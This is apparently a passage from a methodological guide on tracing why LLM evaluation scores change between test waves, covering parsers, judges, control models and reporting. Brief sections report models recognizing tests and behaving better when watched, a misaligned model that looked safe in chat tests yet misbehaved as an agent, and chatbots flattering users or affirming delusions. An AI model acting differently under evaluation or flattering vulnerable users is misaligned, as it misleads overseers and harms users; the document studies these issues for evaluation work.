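A control chart or a jump in complaints can show when a change happened, but not what caused it. A score that differs from the previous wave's doesn't identify the cause either. The evaluator can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the measurement at a time and checking whether the difference goes away. Some of these checks don't require new replies from the tested model.

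### The order of checks

The checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | Likely cause if the difference disappears | What it rules out if the difference remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore both waves' archived replies with one parser | A new parser, or a reply layout that the old one misread | Parsing faults, apart from replies that no parser can read |
| Score both waves with one judge | The change of judge | A change of judge, but not a judge that reacts differently to a new writing style |
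| Repeat the new wave | Chance, or a fault that has since ended | An unlucky new wave, but not a lucky first one |
| Compare the logged requests, and resend the old ones if they differ | A changed setting, or text added by client software | Anything the evaluator sent, but not text the provider adds |
| Try the other prompt formats | A reaction to one wording | A change limited to one wording |
| Query from another account, region or platform | Routing, a staged release or a faulty reseller | A fault on one route, but not a change that reaches everyone |
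| Vary the reasoning setting | A change in how much the model reasons | The amount of reasoning as the only cause |

Rescoring should include checking what the analysis counts. In the first version of the brand study, Żatuchin ran a drift test on a data field that turned out to count the word "Research" in each answer. Reading a few replies next to their recorded values would probably have exposed the mistake, whereas collecting more data would not have.

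The evaluator should start repeating the new wave early, because the changed version may not stay online for long, and can compare the logged requests while the repeat runs. A repeat in June can only show whether the June score was a fluke. To check the March score too, the evaluator should rerun the evaluation on the old version if the provider still offers it under a pinned name.

Two requests that look the same in the evaluator's code can run with different settings if a default has changed. OpenAI changed the default reasoning setting from "medium" in GPT-5 to "none" in GPT-5.1. An evaluator who relied on the default and updated only the model name in November 2025 would also have switched off reasoning.

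Even an explicit reasoning setting can change while keeping the same label. According to the *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking times for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on January 10, 2026, because users preferred faster replies. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too, and restored it on February 4. A wave run at "Extended" during those 25 days would have tested the model with less thinking time. If a score falls only at that setting, a shorter thinking time is a more likely cause than new weights. The evaluator should also test with reasoning off where possible, since the models Kaplan tested showed much more drift that way.

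### A silent update that another route did not confirm

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, attributed a difference to the provider before trying another route to the model. An agent chose at random among 11 prompting strategies, GPT-4o judged its replies, and strategies that won became more likely to be chosen. Liu measured how much the preferences learned on one type of task carried over to another. Zero meant no carry-over, and anything above 0.5 counted as strong.

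The carry-over from text to visual tasks averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs in June. Both batches used the pinned name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through a reseller, api2d. Liu concluded that a silent model update was the "only plausible explanation".

On June 27, Liu sent requests for the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect was back, at an average of 1.25 over five runs. A lasting change in the model behind the name should have affected both routes. OpenAI could have changed the model and then restored it within the month, but a fault at the reseller or in the harness is more likely. (Liu describes DMXAPI as the official API in one passage, and writes in another that nobody attempted a replication on the official API.)

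The zeros should have raised suspicion. Because the agent picks strategies at random, two separate training runs should end with slightly different preferences even if the judge has none. They would match exactly if the preferences never moved from their starting values, for example because the harness skipped verdicts that came back empty or unreadable. The preferences hadn't moved in another GPT-4o result either, which Liu excluded as a "data artifact". The raw verdicts from June would show whether the judge was answering at all.

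### Control models

Rescoring can't undo every change on the evaluator's side. A new machine, a shorter time limit or an update to the harness affects how the model generates replies, not just how the evaluator scores them. To catch such changes, the evaluator can run a control model through the same harness in every wave.

An open-weight model on the evaluator's own computer is the best control for the harness, because its weights and serving software stay fixed. A hosted copy is a poor substitute, because most of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues flagged were in hosted open-weight models.

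A local model doesn't pass through the provider's servers, so it can't reveal changes there. For that, the evaluator needs an older pinned version from the same provider, which is likely to share some of the routing, filters and hardware. It is a less certain control, because the provider might change its serving layer separately. Using both controls helps to locate a change:

| Local open-weight model | Older version from the provider | Tested model | Most likely source |
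|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Harness, parser or judge |
| Stays level | Falls | Falls | The provider's shared serving layer |
| Stays level | Stays level | Falls | The tested model's weights, or a part of the serving layer that only it uses |

The evaluator can also subtract the control's change from the tested model's. If T₁ and T₂ are the tested model's scores in the two waves, and C₁ and C₂ the control's, the difference in differences is

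D = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

D measures the change in the tested model only if everything else that changed would have moved the tested model's score and the control's score by the same number of points. This condition often fails. In Huang's comparison of command-line clients with plainer requests, the share of readable replies differed greatly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and hardly at all for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had been the control, almost none of Haiku's difference would have cancelled out.

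A good control has about the same score as the tested model and formats its replies in a similar way. The score matters because a fault that destroys 5% of all replies at random lowers a score of 82% by 4.1 points but a score of 50% by only 2.5.

Subtraction also adds the control's noise:

Var(D) = Var(T₂ − T₁) + Var(C₂ − C₁) − 2 Cov(T₂ − T₁, C₂ − C₁)

If the two models' errors are independent, the covariance is zero. If the control is also as noisy as the tested model, the standard error of D is √2 (about 1.4) times that of the tested model's change alone. A local control model on a deterministic server adds much less noise because its replies don't vary by chance.

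For this reason, controls are often more useful for detecting a fault than for correcting scores. If the control's result has changed by clearly more than its noise, the evaluator should find and repair the fault rather than adjust for it, since it may have affected the tested model by a different amount.

### From 11 points to 3

Suppose a closed model passes 82% of 500 tasks in March and 71% in June. The June replies have a new layout, and the parser misses some of the answers. Rescoring both months' replies with a repaired parser reduces the fall from 11 points to 6. The evaluator also replaced the judge in May. Using the new judge for both months reduces the fall to 4 points.

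At this stage, 35 tasks have gone from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. This split matches the earlier sample-size example, so the standard error is again 1.4 points and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The evaluator's local control fell by 1 point, losing 20 tasks and gaining 15, with a standard error of 1.2. Subtracting it leaves a fall of 3 points, with a standard error of

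√(1.4² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.8 points

| Stage | Remaining fall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As first scored | 11 points | not meaningful, because the scoring differed |
| One parser for both waves | 6 points | not meaningful, because the judges differed |
| One judge for both waves | 4 points | 1.4 points |
| Control's change subtracted | 3 points | 1.8 points |

The 95% interval now runs from a rise of 0.6 points to a fall of 6.6, so the result is no longer significant. The control changed by less than its standard error, so there is little sign that the harness changed, and the subtraction mostly added noise. The loss of significance therefore doesn't mean that the harness caused the fall.

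More runs of the control would help, and the evaluator can easily do them on their own computer. An evaluator who kept a copy of the March harness can also repeat the control's March wave, which is impossible for a closed model that has changed. If the control's flips are all sampling noise, five runs per wave would reduce its standard error to about 0.5 points. At the noise levels in the sample-size example, collecting four June replies to each task from the tested model would reduce that model's standard error to 1.2 points. The combined standard error would then be about 1.3 points, and a fall that stayed at 3 points would be significant.

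Until then, the evaluator can report that scoring changes account for 7 of the 11 points, and that there is some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a small fall in the model's pass rate. The other prompt formats, accounts and reasoning settings are worth trying only if the fall persists in the larger sample.

### New weights or a new serving layer?

If a difference remains after all of these checks, something on the provider's side has probably changed. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the weights changed, because different changes can produce the same replies. A provider can make a model refuse more requests by retraining it, adding a line to a hidden system prompt or putting a filter in front of it. Some changes are hard to classify as either a change to the weights or a change to something else. For example, storing the same weights at lower precision alters the numbers slightly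 without further training.

A few observations can make one explanation more likely:

- If only some requests on the same day show the change, the provider may be routing them to different servers.
- If an unchanged prompt suddenly contains more input tokens, the provider has probably added text to it.
- If a model without web access begins to answer questions about recent events, it probably has new weights, though the provider could be adding search results behind the scenes.

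The provider nearly always has to confirm the cause, as Anthropic did for its faults and OpenAI did for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Without that confirmation, a report should describe only what the evidence shows. Huang calls the change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 "behavioral drift under an unchanged recorded model identifier", which is accurate whatever caused it.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

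In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking. They found that the same API name, tested two months apart, gave "a complete reversal in behavior".

Each test was a 20-turn conversation that began with one of 14 fixed messages, such as one from a user who has slept for two hours and believes the elevators are responding to their thoughts. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, then played the user, instructed to be trusting and willing to follow the chatbot's lead. Graders marked four good behaviors in the chatbot's replies, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

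To measure change over time, Kirgis and colleagues ran these conversations through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from mid-August conversations that used the same 14 messages. The August conversations, which dated from shortly after GPT-5's launch, came from Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark created by Samuel Paech, who co-wrote the paper. GPT-5, under a dated model name, graded both sets. ChatGPT-5's bad behaviors outweighed its good ones by about ten to one in August, but that ratio had roughly reversed by October. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months.

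Two research assistants also graded the October conversations. Their average scores for ChatGPT-5 were 5.05 for good behavior and 1.95 for bad, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Human grading supports the direction of the October result, but the size of the reversal depends on the grader. The two assistants agreed only moderately with each other: their good and bad totals in each turn had a correlation of 0.52.

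ChatGPT-4o served as an accidental control, and it is the main reason to take the result seriously:

| Explanation | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Only 14 conversations per wave and no repeat run, but a very large swing, while ChatGPT-4o stayed level | Unlikely |
| Different questions | The same 14 opening messages in both waves | Excluded for the openings; the later turns varied |
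| A change in the judge | The same dated judge, and no matching shift for ChatGPT-4o | Unlikely |
| A change in the simulated user or the channel | Either should have affected ChatGPT-4o too | Unlikely, unless only ChatGPT-5 reacted to it |
| A new version behind the name | The name is an alias, and OpenAI released an update on October 3 | Most likely |
| A change in the serving layer alone | The conversations can't distinguish this from new weights | Not excluded by the tests |

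The channel seems to have changed. Spiral-Bench used the model providers' own APIs, according to the paper, while the October conversations went through OpenRouter. That change would have applied to both models, but only one of them behaved differently.

ChatGPT-4o is an imperfect control because it scored 12.70 for bad behavior in October and only 0.29 for good. Its replies contained so little good behavior that its scores would have barely changed if the judge had started rating good behavior more generously. But if the judge had become more lenient about bad behavior, ChatGPT-4o's bad-behavior score would have dropped noticeably, so leniency can't explain why ChatGPT-5's bad-behavior score fell so far.

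The alias gpt-5-chat-latest referred to the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT was using at the time. On October 3, OpenAI announced an updated version, trained to recognize distress, calm conversations down and point people to real-world help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the versions of August 15 and October 3 on the company's own tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% in those about emotional dependence on the chatbot. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, went from 46% to 44%, which could be chance, so someone who monitored only factual accuracy would have missed the update.

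The update matches the reversal in subject, direction and approximate date, and OpenAI described it as training, which suggests new weights. The match isn't complete proof, because "early October" could include days before October 3, and the update was only beginning to reach users then.

Kirgis and colleagues present the reversal as a lesson about the lack of transparency in model updates. Their timeline of ChatGPT's development in 2025 omits the October 3 update, though OpenAI had announced it. Their complaint still has some basis, because the announcement was in the notes for ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's changelog for developers has no entry for the alias that month. OpenAI continues to move such aliases, and on October 7, 2026, it switched chat-latest to a newer version.

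The evidence supports the claim that behavior under an alias drifted, but not that a fixed model changed, and it applies only to the API. In October, ChatGPT-4o scored 7.40 for bad behavior in the ChatGPT app and 12.70 through the API, so the app may not have changed by the same amount as the API between August and October. The paper's remark that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" because models change so fast overstates the problem, because one alias changed substantially in two months while another did not, and OpenAI's own before-and-after tests detected the change.

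### Series that run for years

An evaluation series that runs for years will outlast most of the models it tests. ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-5.1 in March 2026, about four months after its API release. Notice can also be short: OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, though it made no change to the API then.

Before a provider retires an old version, the evaluator should run it and its replacement on the same questions over the same days. This measures the effect of the switch without any difference in harness, judge or date. Providers sometimes keep both versions available. When OpenAI pointed several audio aliases at newer snapshots in January 2026, it listed dated names for the previous ones so developers could still call them.

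Each overlap has its own error, and the errors accumulate. If every comparison has an independent standard error of 1.4 points, a chain of four has a standard error of 1.4 × √4, or 2.8 points. A model that stays available for the whole period, such as a local open-weight model, can show whether the harness has shifted, but it can't replace these comparisons.

Skipping the overlap and carrying the old score forward is risky. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested successive releases of four open model families on the same 200 questions about trustworthiness. Depending on the analysis, scores changed by an average of 6.4 to 9.4 points from one release to the next, several times the change expected from chance. The study covered no closed models, but there is little reason to assume that successive releases of those are more alike.

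Filling in a missing wave with the provider's published scores is also risky. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from previously published figures. Someone who combined the old and new tables could mistake that difference for drift.

The questions also need replacing, and anchor questions, which stay the same in every wave, can link the old test to the new one. They are different from the anchor replies used to check a judge. Suppose an evaluator wants to replace 400 of 500 questions and keep the other 100 as anchors. In one wave, the model answers all 500 old questions and the 400 new ones. If it gets 80% of the old 400 right and 70% of the new 400, the new ones are 10 points harder for this model on this date. The gap may be larger or smaller for the next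 model, so the evaluator has to use the 100 anchors to check whether a 10-point adjustment still works.

**Leaked questions** are one reason to replace a test. If questions and answers appear online, or the provider trains on the requests it receives, a later version may have learned them. A pinned model with fixed weights can't learn the answers this way, though it could look them up if it has web access. The evaluator can check for leaks by keeping some equally hard questions unpublished. Suppose the score rises from 80% to 86% between two versions on public questions, but only from 80% to 81% on unpublished ones. If each change has a standard error of 1.4 points, the 5-point gap between them is about 2.5 times its standard error, which suggests that most of the improvement came from exposure to the public questions. Each time the evaluator sends unpublished questions to a provider, they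 risk leaking too, so it helps to keep a reserve that has never been sent to any model.

Spiral-Bench's opening messages were public, so training on similar conversations might have improved ChatGPT-5's results on them more than its behavior with real users. The gains on OpenAI's own tests make it less likely that the improvement was limited to those 14 messages.

**Scores near the ceiling** make improvement hard to detect. Once a model gets 98% of a test right, its score can rise by at most 2 points however much the model improves, while a decline remains fully visible. The remaining errors may also be faults in the answer key. A control that scores close to 100% is unsuitable because it has little room to rise with the tested model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page comparing that model with others, lists scores of 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 22% on the hardest tier of the math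 test FrontierMath. The best scores any model has reached are now 96% and 100%. The evaluator should add harder questions well before scores get this high, while the old ones can still show differences.

**Recognizing tests** can make a model's behavior appear to improve when it hasn't changed in ordinary use. Kaplan cites research showing that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that larger models are better at it. If each new version recognizes more of the questions and behaves better when it does, its safety score will improve even if its behavior with real users stays the same. Kaplan also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

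The effect of test recognition on behavior is less clear. One study that Kaplan cites found little effect when reasoning models remarked that they were in a test. Another found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests did not show less drift than the others. Evaluators of closed models can run the same check by having people rate how artificial each question looks, then comparing the change on the most and least artificial ones. A larger improvement on the artificial questions would be a warning sign, but equal changes wouldn't rule out recognition, because a model may recognize both kinds as tests.

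Varying the type of task also offers some protection. Kaplan describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which extra safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look safe in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

### A reporting checklist

A report that two waves differ, or that they don't, should contain enough detail for a reader to repeat the checks:

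1. State which behavior changed, under which model name, through which channel and between which dates. Say whether the claim covers only these questions, all questions of this kind, or a capability.
2. Say whether the name is pinned or an alias, and give the platform, account type, region and time of the requests.
3. Publish the complete requests, including every setting and any text that client software added. Report how much reasoning the model used, along with the setting requested.
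4. Describe the questions: how many there are, which ones belong together, how many formats and replies each has, and whether they were public before the test.
5. Give the result of the null test and the minimum detectable change.
6. Report the paired change with its confidence interval, and how many questions the model gained and lost. For a claim of stability, give the equivalence bound.
7. Name the parser and judge that scored both waves. Report the shares of unreadable, truncated and refused replies, and the judge's error rates in each wave.
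8. Give the control models' scores in both waves, and show the result with and without subtracting their change.
9. List every check in the order of its use and how much of the difference it removed, including checks that removed nothing.
10. Disclose how many waves, models and measures the study examined, and which comparisons the evaluator planned in advance.
11. Cite the provider's changelogs, product notes and incident reports for the period, with the date of the last search.
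12. Name the explanations that remain, and attribute the change to new weights only if there is specific evidence for that.
13. Release the raw replies. If the questions have to stay secret, release a sample and let an independent person check the rest.
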